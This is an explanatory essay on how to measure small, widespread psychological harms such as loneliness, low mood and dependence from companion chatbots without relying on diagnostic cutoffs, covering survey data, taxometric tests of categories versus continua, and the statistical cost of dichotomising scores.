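# Measuring diffuse psychological harm from companion chatbots without diagnostic cutoffs

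## Companion chatbots, diffuse harm and diagnostic cutoffs

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. A few users have been severely harmed, and their cases have led to lawsuits and news coverage. Regular use may also leave many people lonelier, more dependent or less satisfied with life, by amounts too small for a doctor to notice in any one of them. Safety statistics that count only diagnoses and emergencies would miss such a change, however many people it affected.

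Take an invented user, Ruth, who is 34 and talks to a chatbot most evenings. In January she fills in a loneliness questionnaire with scores from 20 (least lonely) to 80, and gets 41. A year later she gets 43. Over the same year her score on a standard depression questionnaire goes from 5 to 6, where 10 is the usual point for a closer look. She sees her friends a little less often than she did. She has no diagnosis and no complaint to make, and nobody would open a file on her, since people's scores drift by a point or two for all sorts of reasons. Now suppose that ten million users had the same year, and that the chatbot was the reason. That would be 20 million points of extra loneliness, and a count of clinical cases would show none of it, because nobody in the example crossed the line. (Whether it makes sense to add points across people is a question of its own.)

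### How many people use chatbots for company

Companion chatbots are defined by use because so much companion use happens on ordinary chatbots. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes a range from Replika and Character.ai, two platforms known for their AI characters, to ChatGPT and Claude. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts any AI system that provides a human with companionship, whatever its designer intended. Under this definition, someone who uses ChatGPT for invoices all day and talks to it about a divorce at night is a companion user during the second activity.

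Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, questioned 2,028 UK adults before a month-long experiment. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The figure for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT was 68%, against only 5% for purpose-built companion products (the 68% must be a share of the companionship users, as it is larger than 33%). The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had signed up to an experiment that involved talking to an AI, so it probably leans towards people comfortable with chatbots. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 adults in December 2025, reports that 31% of regular users of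 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, turned to them for personal and emotional support. This isn't directly comparable with the 33%, because the share of all adults would be lower.

US surveys show how much a question's wording can change the answer. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that about half used chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A Pew chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, puts use for emotional support or advice at 10% and for companionship at 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots, according to another Pew chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Three months later, however, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI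 companion users".

Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. Elon's researchers counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was entertainment, reported by 66% of the group. This group made up 27% of internet users. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4%. Yet 38% of the group, or about 10% of internet users, agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". The same survey therefore supports estimates of 5%, 10% or 27%, depending on the definition. Even Pew's 4% is more than ten million American adults.

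Use is heavier among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey, published in November 2026, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too. For the United States, AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* cites two surveys by the research institute RAND, in which the share of adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% in November. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports an Ipsos BVA survey in which nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany,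 Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. One such conversation doesn't make the chatbot a companion, so this figure is best read as an upper limit on companion use.

### Diffuse harm and severe harm

Diffuse harm is a small worsening across many users, most of whom never meet the criteria for a disorder. Six candidate harms recur in the literature. Researchers have reason to look for them, and the purpose of measuring them is to find out whether chatbots cause any of them.

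Three concern how people feel. Loneliness is the sense of having less company, or less closeness, than one wants. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their own life, and it can slip without any particular distress. Low mood is the mild end of what depression questionnaires measure. Chatbots could plausibly push any of these in either direction. Maurich Novelli and colleagues mention evidence of short-term relief from loneliness and of better mood, and in the Elon University survey 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, against 16% who felt worse. (Those are current users, though. People whom a chatbot made miserable may well have stopped.)

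The other three concern what people do. Dependence here means a pull towards the chatbot that comes to exceed its benefits. Kirk and colleagues describe it as a separation between "liking", the pleasure an activity gives, and "wanting", the drive to go back to it. Among Elon's companion users, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". This is a sign of attachment but not yet of dependence, since people also miss things that are good for them. Displacement occurs when chatbot use replaces time with people or other beneficial activities. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or substitutes for them. Lost sleep is a form of displacement worth measuring separately because poor sleep can itself lower mood the next day.

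Knox and colleagues give a longer list of harms, including reduced autonomy, deception and a weaker sense of belonging to groups. They say their account of how chatbots might lead to these harms is speculative and leave it for others to test. Some of these harms would be hard to ask about in a questionnaire, whereas there are established ways to ask about the six above.

Measuring severe harm is a different task from measuring diffuse harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article written largely by psychiatric researchers, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. It also describes less obvious harms, including compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can occur even when the chatbot has written nothing overtly unsafe. Kirk and colleagues similarly divide dependence in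 general into a rare, severe form and a common, mild excess that crowds out sleep, exercise or socialising.

Severe and diffuse harm can occur together, in one population or in one person. Morrin suggests that milder changes may come before a marked breakdown, and compares focusing only on the breakdown to running an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already visibly jaundiced. Knox and colleagues call the suicides allegedly linked to AI companions the most visible part of a broader spectrum. Such a spectrum is plausible, but it does not mean that Ruth is heading for a crisis, or that one number can measure both kinds of harm. A chatbot could make the average user a little less lonely and still be dangerous to a few people prone to psychosis. It could also make millions of people sleep slightly worse without causing a single emergency in a year. Measuring severe harm requires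 finding and counting events, but diffuse harm has no events to count, so investigators have to compare averages.

### Scores, standard deviations and cutoffs

Psychologists can't observe loneliness or depression directly, so they ask several questions, turn the answers into numbers and add them up. The total is the score. They use it to infer the trait, which is the person's actual level of loneliness or depression.

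The PHQ-9 is a widely used depression questionnaire with nine items, such as "Little interest or pleasure in doing things". People rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. By convention, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms.

How big is one point? That depends on how much people differ to begin with, and the usual yardstick is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pools 100 studies with 44,503 participants; those without major depression had a mean score of 4 and an SD of 4. An SD effect is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD:

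$$d = \frac{M_{\text{chatbot}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{SD}$$

If the average PHQ-9 score rose by one point in a population like that one, the effect would be 1/4, or 0.25 SD. If the SD on Ruth's loneliness questionnaire is 10, a two-point rise is 0.2 SD. Dividing by the SD makes the two effects comparable even though the questionnaires have different lengths. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect. If scores are bell-shaped, it moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile.

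A change of that size is close to meaningless for a single person. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a report of a Swedish trial, gives a correlation of 0.84 between PHQ-9 scores when the same people answer twice. With an SD of 4, that implies random error of about 1.6 points in any one score ($4\sqrt{1-0.84}$) and about 2.3 points in the difference between two scores. This estimate is rough because the correlation and SD come from different groups of people, but Ruth's move from 5 to 6 is well within that error. The report also cites a suggestion that a PHQ-9 change becomes clinically relevant at 5 points.

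Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so an error of 2.3 points for one person becomes 0.02 points for the average of 10,000 users, and a true average shift of one point would be easy to detect. A large sample cannot remove an error that pushes everyone's score the same way, such as a seasonal effect when people are asked first in June and again in January.

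A cutoff is the score at or above which a person counts as a case. On the PHQ-9 it is usually 10. It is used mainly to select people for a full interview, and it works reasonably well for that. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that a cutoff of 10 flags 85% of the people whom a semi-structured clinical interview identifies as depressed and correctly excludes 85% of the rest. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people have major depression, about the proportion in the pooled studies. The cutoff would flag 85 of them, along with 135 of the 900 who do not have it. More than half of the people flagged would therefore not be depressed according to the interview, which is tolerable if the next step is a conversation with a clinician.

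The scores have no gap at 10. In the pooled data, people with major depression averaged 13 with an SD of 6, so many of them score below 10, as do many people without it. The best cutoff varied by study from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Much of that variation is probably chance, because the median study had only 28 cases. Researchers test separately whether depression has a natural boundary anywhere.

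A cutoff designed to identify patients can miss changes when it is used to track a population. When Ruth's score rises from 5 to 6, the number of cases stays the same, but another user whose score rises by the same amount, from 9 to 10, becomes a new case.

### Harm compared with what

The two-point rise in Ruth's loneliness score doesn't by itself show that the chatbot harmed her. Counterfactual harm is the difference between how a person fares and how the same person would have fared otherwise, in this case without the chatbot. If Ruth would have stayed at 41 without it, the chatbot raised her score by two points. If a friend moved away that spring and Ruth would have reached 46 without the chatbot, it kept her score three points lower than it would have been, even though she ended the year lonelier than she began it.

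Only one of the two years takes place, so no one can measure the difference from Ruth's own record, and she can't simply report it either. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans most commonly say chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or their relationships, and only 7% of Elon's companion users said their bot at times made them feel lonely. These answers are evidence against large, obvious effects but much weaker evidence against small ones. A person who has drifted two points in a year can't feel how much each cause contributed, so Ruth would very likely answer "neither" in every version of the story.

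Comparing users with non-users does not establish whether chatbots cause harm either. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers stated that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link. Gault notes that young people with no friendships, online or in person, stood out for often having no trusted adult outside the family. Lacking such an adult could affect both a person's loneliness and their use of chatbots. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning at random what each person uses and then comparing the groups' averages.

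Measuring harm also requires a choice of comparison. Knox and colleagues use two: a world without the AI companion, and a world in which its makers had designed it more responsibly. These can give opposite results. If Ruth scores 43 with her current chatbot but would have scored 45 with none and 40 with one that occasionally nudged her to ring a friend, her chatbot helped her by two points on the first comparison and harmed her by three on the second. The first comparison bears on whether people should use such products at all, and the second on how companies should build them. Knox and colleagues consider only substantial harm. A measure of diffuse harm uses their comparison without that restriction, so it counts even a two-point difference in full.

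## Testing whether a condition is a category or a continuum

Depression scores show no gap at the usual cutoff of 10. That doesn't prove that depression has no natural boundary, because a questionnaire can blur a boundary that exists. A person is either pregnant or not, but if researchers tried to detect pregnancy by asking about nausea, tiredness and back pain, the total scores would form a smooth spread, and many pregnant people would score below people who had merely slept badly. Psychologists call a category with a natural boundary a taxon. On a continuum, people differ only by degree, and any line between the ill and the well is a convention.

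The psychologist Paul Meehl asked how researchers could tell whether a trait they can't observe directly is a taxon (a category) or a continuum. He suspected that vulnerability to schizophrenia was a taxon, and *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) traces the family of tests called taxometric analysis to that suspicion.

Plotting the scores is not enough to tell a category from a continuum. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores, the combined plot has a single hump unless their averages are more than 2 SD apart. Meehl's tests therefore examine how the relationships between several measures of the same trait, called indicators, change from one end of the scale to the other.

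### Finding a hidden boundary

MAXCOV (maximum covariance) needs three indicators, which for chatbot dependence might be distress when the service is down, failed attempts to cut down, and giving up evenings with friends. Suppose users fall into two groups, dependent and not dependent, and the three indicators are uncorrelated within each group. Distress and failed attempts will still be correlated in the whole sample, because dependent users tend to score high on both and other users low on both. This correlation comes entirely from mixing the groups, so it disappears when only dependent users are included.

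The researcher sorts people by the third indicator, evenings given up, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two indicators within each slice. (The covariance of two measures is the average product of their deviations from their means.) The bottom slices contain almost no dependent users, and the top slices contain almost only dependent users. The covariance should peak in a slice between them, where the two groups are evenly mixed.

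The height of the peak takes only a few lines to derive. Let $p$ be the share of dependent users in a slice and $q = 1-p$ the share of the rest. Let $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ be the differences between the two groups' averages on distress and on failed attempts. The slice's own average lies between the two groups, so dependent users are on average $q\Delta_x$ above it and the rest $p\Delta_x$ below it, and likewise for $y$. Averaging the products over both groups gives

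$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = p\,(q\Delta_x)(q\Delta_y) + q\,(-p\Delta_x)(-p\Delta_y) = pq\,(q+p)\,\Delta_x\Delta_y = pq\,\Delta_x\Delta_y$$

The product $pq$ is largest at an even mix, where it is 1/4. If the groups differ by 2 SD on both indicators, the covariance in an evenly mixed slice is 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1.0. In a slice with 10% dependent users, the covariance is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, and in a slice with none it is zero.

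A continuum produces no such peak. Evenings given up is an imperfect measure of dependence, so people within any one slice still differ in how dependent they are. Those differences make distress and failed attempts go together to about the same extent in every slice, so the plot is flat.

MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") needs only two indicators. The researcher ranks people by one indicator, cuts the ranking at a series of points, and at each cut subtracts the second indicator's average below the cut from its average above. If there are two groups, the difference is largest at the cut that separates them best. On a continuum, the differences form a bowl-shaped curve, lowest in the middle, where the cut puts many nearly average people on both sides, and highest near the ends, where a few extreme people are compared with everyone else.

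The table compares two artificial populations. One is an even mix of two groups 2 SD apart on every indicator. The other is a bell-shaped continuum with the same overall spread and the same correlation, 0.5, between any two indicators. All values are in units of the within-group SD.

| Position of the slice or cut (SD from the midpoint) | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAXCOV, two groups | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
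| MAXCOV, continuum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MAMBAC, two groups | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| MAMBAC, continuum | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.43 |

An ordinary correlation could not tell these populations apart, but the curves have plainly different shapes.

*On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes two further procedures. MAXEIG extends MAXCOV to many indicators at once by replacing the single covariance with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which reflects how strongly the indicators vary together. L-Mode ("latent mode") uses factor analysis to combine all the indicators into one estimate of each person's level, then plots the distribution of those estimates. Two humps suggest a taxon, and one hump suggests a continuum. This can work where a plot of a single indicator fails, because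 combining indicators cancels some of their noise. For example, if three indicators each separate the groups by 2 SD and are uncorrelated within each group, the groups are about 3.5 SD apart on the combined score.

Real data are seldom this clear. If only 10% of users were dependent, the evenly mixed slice would be 2.1 SD above the average of the non-dependent users, and only about 6% of the sample would score higher. The peak would then be at the far right of the plot, with few people to estimate it from. A continuum can produce a similar plot. Because most people would answer "never" to most questions about dependence, nearly all the variation would be among high scorers, and the covariance would rise at that end even without a taxon.

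### The comparison curve fit index

Researchers used to judge taxometric curves mainly by eye. In 2007 Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced a better method, which is to find out what the curves would look like for this particular questionnaire under each hypothesis. The researcher simulates one large population with two groups and another with a continuum, giving both the same score distributions and correlations as the real data, lopsidedness included. Samples from each population go through the same procedures as the real data. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) then shows which set of simulated curves the real curve resembles more:

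$$\text{CCFI} = \frac{\text{Fit}_{\text{dim}}}{\text{Fit}_{\text{dim}} + \text{Fit}_{\text{cat}}}$$

Each "Fit" is the root-mean-square distance between the real curve and the simulated one, so a larger value means a worse match. If the real curve is 0.03 away from the continuum's curve and 0.07 away from the taxon's curve, the CCFI is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.07) = 0.30. The index runs from 0 (a perfect match to the continuum) to 1 (a perfect match to the taxon). By the usual convention, values below 0.45 favour a continuum, values above 0.55 favour a taxon, and values in between are ambiguous. Stamovlasis and colleagues use a wider ambiguous band, from 0.40 to 0.60.

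Haslam and colleagues cite simulations in which the average CCFI across several procedures identified the true structure 99.4% of the time, but that figure applies to data that suit the method. Stamovlasis and colleagues list the usual requirements: at least 300 people, answers with at least four ordered levels, indicators on which the supposed groups differ by at least 1.25 SD, and correlations between indicators of no more than 0.30 within each group. The CCFI also compares only two structures. It can show that a continuum fits better than two groups, but it would still favour one of these if the true structure were something else.

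### A worked example: callousness in German teenagers

Some teenagers show little guilt, little empathy and little concern about how they perform at school. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits, and the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, treats them as a category. A young person with conduct disorder gets an extra label if they show at least two of four such features. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* (Kliem, Krieg and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such a category exists, using a survey of 3,878 ninth graders with an average age of 15.

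The students rated 24 statements about themselves from 0 ("not at all true") to 3 ("definitely true"). The researchers grouped the statements into three indicators called uncaring, unemotional and callous. To check whether the data were suitable, they used a version of the DSM-5 rule to assign 313 students (8.1%) to a provisional taxon. These students differed from the rest by 0.86 to 1.64 SD across the indicators, with an average of 1.16. The average correlation between indicators was 0.31 in the whole sample, 0.12 inside the provisional taxon and 0.27 outside it.

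They then simulated two populations of 100,000, one with a taxon and one with a continuum, drew 100 samples from each, and ran MAXEIG, MAMBAC and L-Mode on the real data and every sample. Because the true size of any taxon was unknown, they repeated the analysis for every assumed size from 2.5% to 97.5% in steps of 2.5 points. If a taxon exists, the CCFI should be highest when the assumed size is close to the real one.

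The CCFI was 0.320 for MAXEIG, 0.355 for MAMBAC and 0.289 for L-Mode, with an overall value of 0.316. That is well below 0.45, and it means that the real curves were less than half as far from the continuum's curves as from the taxon's. The team also tried three other ways of grouping the statements, and analysed boys and girls separately. All 12 overall values fell between 0.248 and 0.376. (These are not 12 independent confirmations, since they come from the same students answering the same questions.)

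The indicators are the weak point because they separate the proposed groups by an average of 1.16 SD, below the required 1.25, which makes a real boundary harder to detect. Kliem and colleagues argue that the difficulty of finding indicators that separate the groups well may itself be indirect evidence of a continuum. That is possible, but a poor questionnaire would cause the same difficulty. Their conclusion has better support from the simulations, because the simulated taxon data had equally weak indicators and the real curves still matched the continuum much more closely.

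### What 317 tests found

Haslam and colleagues pooled every taxometric finding using the CCFI that they could locate up to January 2020, a total of 317 findings from 183 articles. Of the findings, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured a taxon and 24 were ambiguous, so the ratio of continuum to taxon findings is about 4.5 to 1. The ratio in the paper's summary is five to one, which is right only if the ambiguous findings count as evidence against a taxon. The pooled CCFI was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

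Mental disorders were not significantly more likely than ordinary personality differences to be taxa, or distinct categories. One of 44 findings on anxiety supported a taxon, as did five of 25 on mood disorders, including depression. Of the possible harms from chatbots, this literature covers low mood best, and low mood looks like a continuum. Haslam and colleagues' examples of traits in each domain include neither loneliness nor life satisfaction, so the case that those two are continua rests mainly on analogy with mood and personality.

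Haslam and colleagues don't think the tests are missing rare taxa by sampling too few of their members. Clinical samples contain many more ill people than community samples do, yet the average CCFI for mental disorders was almost the same in both, at 0.401 and 0.410. Larger samples did not produce more taxa either.

The simulations made a large difference. Of another 185 findings from studies that had not used the CCFI, 58% favoured a taxon, compared with 17% of the findings that had used it. The contrast is sharpest for Meehl's own subject, schizotypy, the set of traits thought to signal vulnerability to schizophrenia. There, 29 of 33 findings from older methods supported a taxon, compared with only one of 11 that used the CCFI.

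This evidence has shaped newer ways of classifying mental illness. *Dimensional diagnosis can improve theory building and testing in psychopathology research* (Conway, 2026) cites it in support of HiTOP, a system that rates a person's level of insomnia, for example, whereas an ordinary diagnosis would sort people into those with clinically significant insomnia and those without.

Haslam and colleagues looked for exceptions, meaning traits where most findings favoured a taxon and at least two research groups had found one. Six psychological traits met both criteria: alcohol use disorder, problem gambling, suicide risk, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of rage), autism and paedophilia. Two of the six are addictions, and nicotine addiction would have been a third if a separate group had repeated the result. Haslam and colleagues speculate that such taxa form through learning,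 as a strong motive draws some people into a distinct pattern of behaviour. If so, dependence on a chatbot would be more likely to be a taxon than loneliness or low mood.

The same researchers acknowledge that the evidence for these exceptions is thin. Apart from paedophilia, each of the six had only a single replication. Four findings support a taxon for paedophilia and three contradict it. Suicide risk would not be on the list if one contrary finding about suicidal thoughts were counted. With more than 100 traits studied, a few taxa could also be replicated by chance.

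### How recruitment can create a category

*Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies, containing 85 analyses, of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders. All five studies that tested ADHD as a disorder favoured a continuum for it, as did both studies of language impairment. All four studies of autism as a disorder, one of which also tested ADHD, reported a taxon (a distinct category) for autism in at least some of their analyses.

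The four autism studies also shared a flaw that the reviewers call artificial admixture. Researchers had combined people from different sources or chosen them by different criteria, typically patients from clinics and comparison subjects from elsewhere. Merging two such samples can leave out many of the people who fall between them. Across the review, 20 of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected admixture found a taxon (64.5%), compared with eight of the 54 that probably had no admixture (14.8%).

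Toffalini and colleagues showed that admixture alone could cause this by simulating a trait that was a pure continuum. They gave a diagnosis to everyone in the top 1%, drew 1,000 people from the general population, and added 1,000 diagnosed people. In 1,000 repetitions the median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so every run gave strong but false support for a taxon.

Recruitment may have created the apparent category in *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* (Hilbert, Wilfley and colleagues, 2010). The study included 151 women with binge eating disorder, 102 with a mood or anxiety disorder, and 259 with no psychiatric diagnosis. It excluded comparison women who had ever had clinically significant symptoms of an eating disorder. All 24 raters who were blind to the hypothesis judged that the main curve showed a taxon, or distinct category, but the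 entry rules had removed most of the women who would have filled the middle of a continuum.

It is unclear how common this problem is. Haslam and colleagues recorded which studies used combined samples and, after controlling for each study's topic, found no significant link between combined samples and the CCFI. Toffalini and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for topic. Every study of autism as a disorder involved some admixture, so their percentages can't separate the effect of admixture from a real difference between autism and ADHD. Their simulation is also extreme, since half the sample comes from the top 1%, although they consider it broadly in line with the studies they reviewed. Admixture can make a continuum look like a taxon, but milder forms may have little effect.

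The review also found that only seven of the 14 studies gave enough information to judge the correlations within groups, and only five reported how skewed their indicators were. Three relied on inspecting the curves by eye.

In a second simulation, Toffalini and colleagues drew 2,000 people from the same continuum without any admixture. The median CCFI was 0.47, inside the ambiguous band, and the middle 95% of results ran from 0.40 to 0.58. The likely reason is that the indicators correlated at about 0.60 among people without a diagnosis, twice the recommended limit. This may be hard to avoid on a true continuum, because an indicator that separates patients sharply from others must follow the trait closely, and two such indicators will correlate with each other among patients and non-patients alike. Ambiguous results are therefore weak evidence against a continuum, and the 99.4% accuracy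 figure shouldn't be relied on when data don't meet the method's recommendations.

### Gaming, gambling and chatbots

Of the conditions that have been tested, the most similar to chatbot dependence is probably internet gaming disorder, a pattern of gaming that a person can't control and that damages the rest of life. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (Kliem, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 36,630 German ninth graders, collected between 2013 and 2019. Its nine indicators followed the DSM-5 symptoms, including preoccupation, withdrawal, failed attempts to stop, giving up other activities and gaming to escape a bad mood. Researchers could ask about any of these in relation to a chatbot.

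The CCFI was 0.311 with all nine symptoms, and 0.175 with four indicators based on the World Health Organization's narrower definition. For boys the values were 0.162 and 0.046, and for girls 0.390 and 0.268. All six values favour a continuum. The sample came from ordinary school classes, so the researchers had not created a gap in the scores by recruiting patients. But the answers were all self-reports from one age group in one German state, and 31% to 59% of the intended students did not take part, depending on the survey. Heavy gamers who skip school could be over-represented among the missing students.

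Results for gambling are less consistent. Kliem and colleagues describe a British study that found strong evidence of a taxon, a South African study that found modest evidence, and a study of internet sports gambling that found no support for one. The difference between gambling and gaming may be real, since gamblers in debt have a reason to continue that gamers lack. It could also reflect the ages of the people studied or the questions they were asked.

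Other studies do sort gamers or smartphone users into groups. *The latent profile analysis of Chinese adolescents' gaming disorder* divides 5,988 students into four groups, from "healthy gamers" (57%) to "gamers with disorder" (7%). *Latent profiles of problematic smartphone use severity* (2023) applies the same technique to 1,797 high-school students. Neither result shows that the groups are real categories. In *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018) point out that latent class analysis, a related method, assumes from the start that categories exist. It will divide even a continuum into bands.

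Mixed models pose a more serious challenge. *In search of the optimum structural model for Internet Gaming Disorder* (Stavropoulos, Gomez and Griffiths, 2021) compared several models in 738 gamers and found most support for a hybrid of category and dimension, though other models were also plausible. *Problematic use of the Internet is a unidimensional quasi-trait* likewise describes one group essentially free of problems and another whose members vary by degree. A similar structure would make sense for chatbots. Someone who has used one twice doesn't meaningfully belong on a scale of dependence, while regular users could range from mild attachment to serious trouble. A standard taxometric test would not reveal this structure because it compares only a pure category with a pure continuum.

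None of these studies tested dependence on chatbots. When Kliem and colleagues surveyed the research on behavioural addictions in September 2025, they reported earlier taxometric findings only for gambling. Whether chatbot dependence is a taxon, a continuum or a hybrid is therefore unknown, and the results for gaming and gambling differ.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. It would need a sample of ordinary users large enough to include a reasonable number of dependent ones. If 2% were dependent, 5,000 users would include about 100. Adding volunteers from a support group for people who feel addicted to their chatbot would raise that number quickly, but it could also make dependence look like a separate category just because the sample combined two different groups.

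### What the answer would and would not settle

If dependence is a continuum, as low mood seems to be, no natural boundary separates the dependent from everyone else. A cutoff could still be useful. Toffalini and colleagues accept practical thresholds based on severity, impairment and the likely benefit of help, and Kliem and colleagues want thresholds for gaming based on outside consequences such as truancy. But it would be a mistake to treat a cutoff as the point where harm begins, and splitting scores into two groups loses statistical information.

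Even when a condition is a continuum, harm may not rise evenly with the score. The depth of water in a swimming pool is continuous, but for a child who can't swim the danger rises steeply over a few centimetres around chin height. Loneliness could work the same way. Ruth, the invented user whose score went from 41 to 43, may have lost something that matters, or the first 20 points above the minimum may do people no harm. Every CCFI reported so far is compatible with either possibility. To find out, researchers would have to measure separately how people function at each level. Toffalini and colleagues cite such a measurement for ADHD, in which impairment rose continuously with symptoms and showed no discrete threshold. Researchers need the same sort of evidence for companion chatbots before they can say how much a two-point change matters.

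Finding a continuum also doesn't show how any one person changes. Taxometric studies usually compare many people at one moment, and people can be spread evenly along a scale even if they moved along it in jumps. The test therefore doesn't support the claim by Stamovlasis and colleagues (2025) that a dimensional trait changes smoothly and linearly, whereas a taxon changes in jumps. Household savings form a continuum, for example, yet a family can lose all of its savings in a day. Similarly, a user's attachment to a chatbot might grow slowly for months or rise sharply in the week after a break-up. Only repeated measurements of the same users can distinguish these patterns.

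Even if chatbot dependence were a taxon, people outside it could still suffer milder harm. They would differ from one another in sleep, mood and time with friends, and a chatbot could worsen all three without making them dependent.

A taxon would, however, change how to interpret an average difference. Suppose a trial found that chatbot users scored 0.1 SD higher on dependence than a comparison group. Every user's score might have risen by 0.1 SD, which would be diffuse harm. Or one user in 20 might have risen by 2 SD, into a distinct dependent group, while the other 19 stayed the same. Both cases produce the same average, so researchers have to compare the full distribution of chatbot users' scores with that of the comparison group to tell them apart.

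## What is lost when scores are cut into cases and non-cases

Researchers can compare full distributions only if they keep the scores. Often they pick a cutoff, sort people into cases and non-cases, and compare the counts, which statisticians call dichotomising. With a cutoff of 10 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, scores of 0 and 9 both count as non-cases, and scores of 10 and 27 both count as cases.

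Suppose that loneliness scores follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve and that a chatbot worsens every user's score by 0.10 SD, half of what psychologists call a small effect. Researchers run a trial in which one arm uses the chatbot and the other doesn't.

Suppose researchers set the cutoff at 1.28 SD above the comparison arm's average, so that the loneliest 10% of that arm count as cases. If everyone in the chatbot arm has moved up by 0.10 SD, the same cutoff is only 1.18 SD above their average, and 11.9% of them count as cases. Fewer than two in every 100 chatbot users became new cases, although all of them got lonelier.

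A much stricter cutoff might catch only 0.15% of people, the share of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI has reported for some of its most serious categories. The same shift raises that share to about 0.21%, or six extra cases per 10,000 people. That is a relative increase of nearly 40%, but with so few cases, chance changes the count a great deal.

How many people would the trial need? The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. For a difference of $d$ SD between average scores, the number per arm is

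$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With $d = 0.10$ this is about 1,570. For a difference between two shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| What the researchers compare | Comparison arm | Chatbot arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the full scores | 0 | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
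| Share above the comparison arm's median | 50% | 54.0% | 2,470 |
| Share above the 10% cutoff | 10% | 11.9% | 4,400 |
| Share above the 0.15% cutoff | 0.15% | 0.21% | 87,000 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the trial in the bottom row. Few universities could.

### The efficiency formula

The loss depends only on where the cutoff falls. Let $\delta$ be the shift in SD units, $n$ the number of people per arm, and $p$ the share of people above a cutoff $c$. With the full scores, the expected difference between the arms is $\delta$ and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\delta\sqrt{n/2}$.

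With the cutoff, the signal is the rise in the share of cases. Moving the whole curve up by a small $\delta$ pushes a thin strip of people over the line. The strip is $\delta$ wide and as tall as the normal curve at the cutoff, written $\phi(c)$, so the share rises by about $\phi(c)\,\delta$. The standard error of a difference between two shares is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, which makes the ratio of signal to noise

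$$\frac{\phi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\;\delta\sqrt{n/2}$$

That is the full-score ratio multiplied by $\phi(c)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The sample a trial needs depends on the square of the ratio, so the efficiency of the cutoff is

$$E = \frac{\phi(c)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

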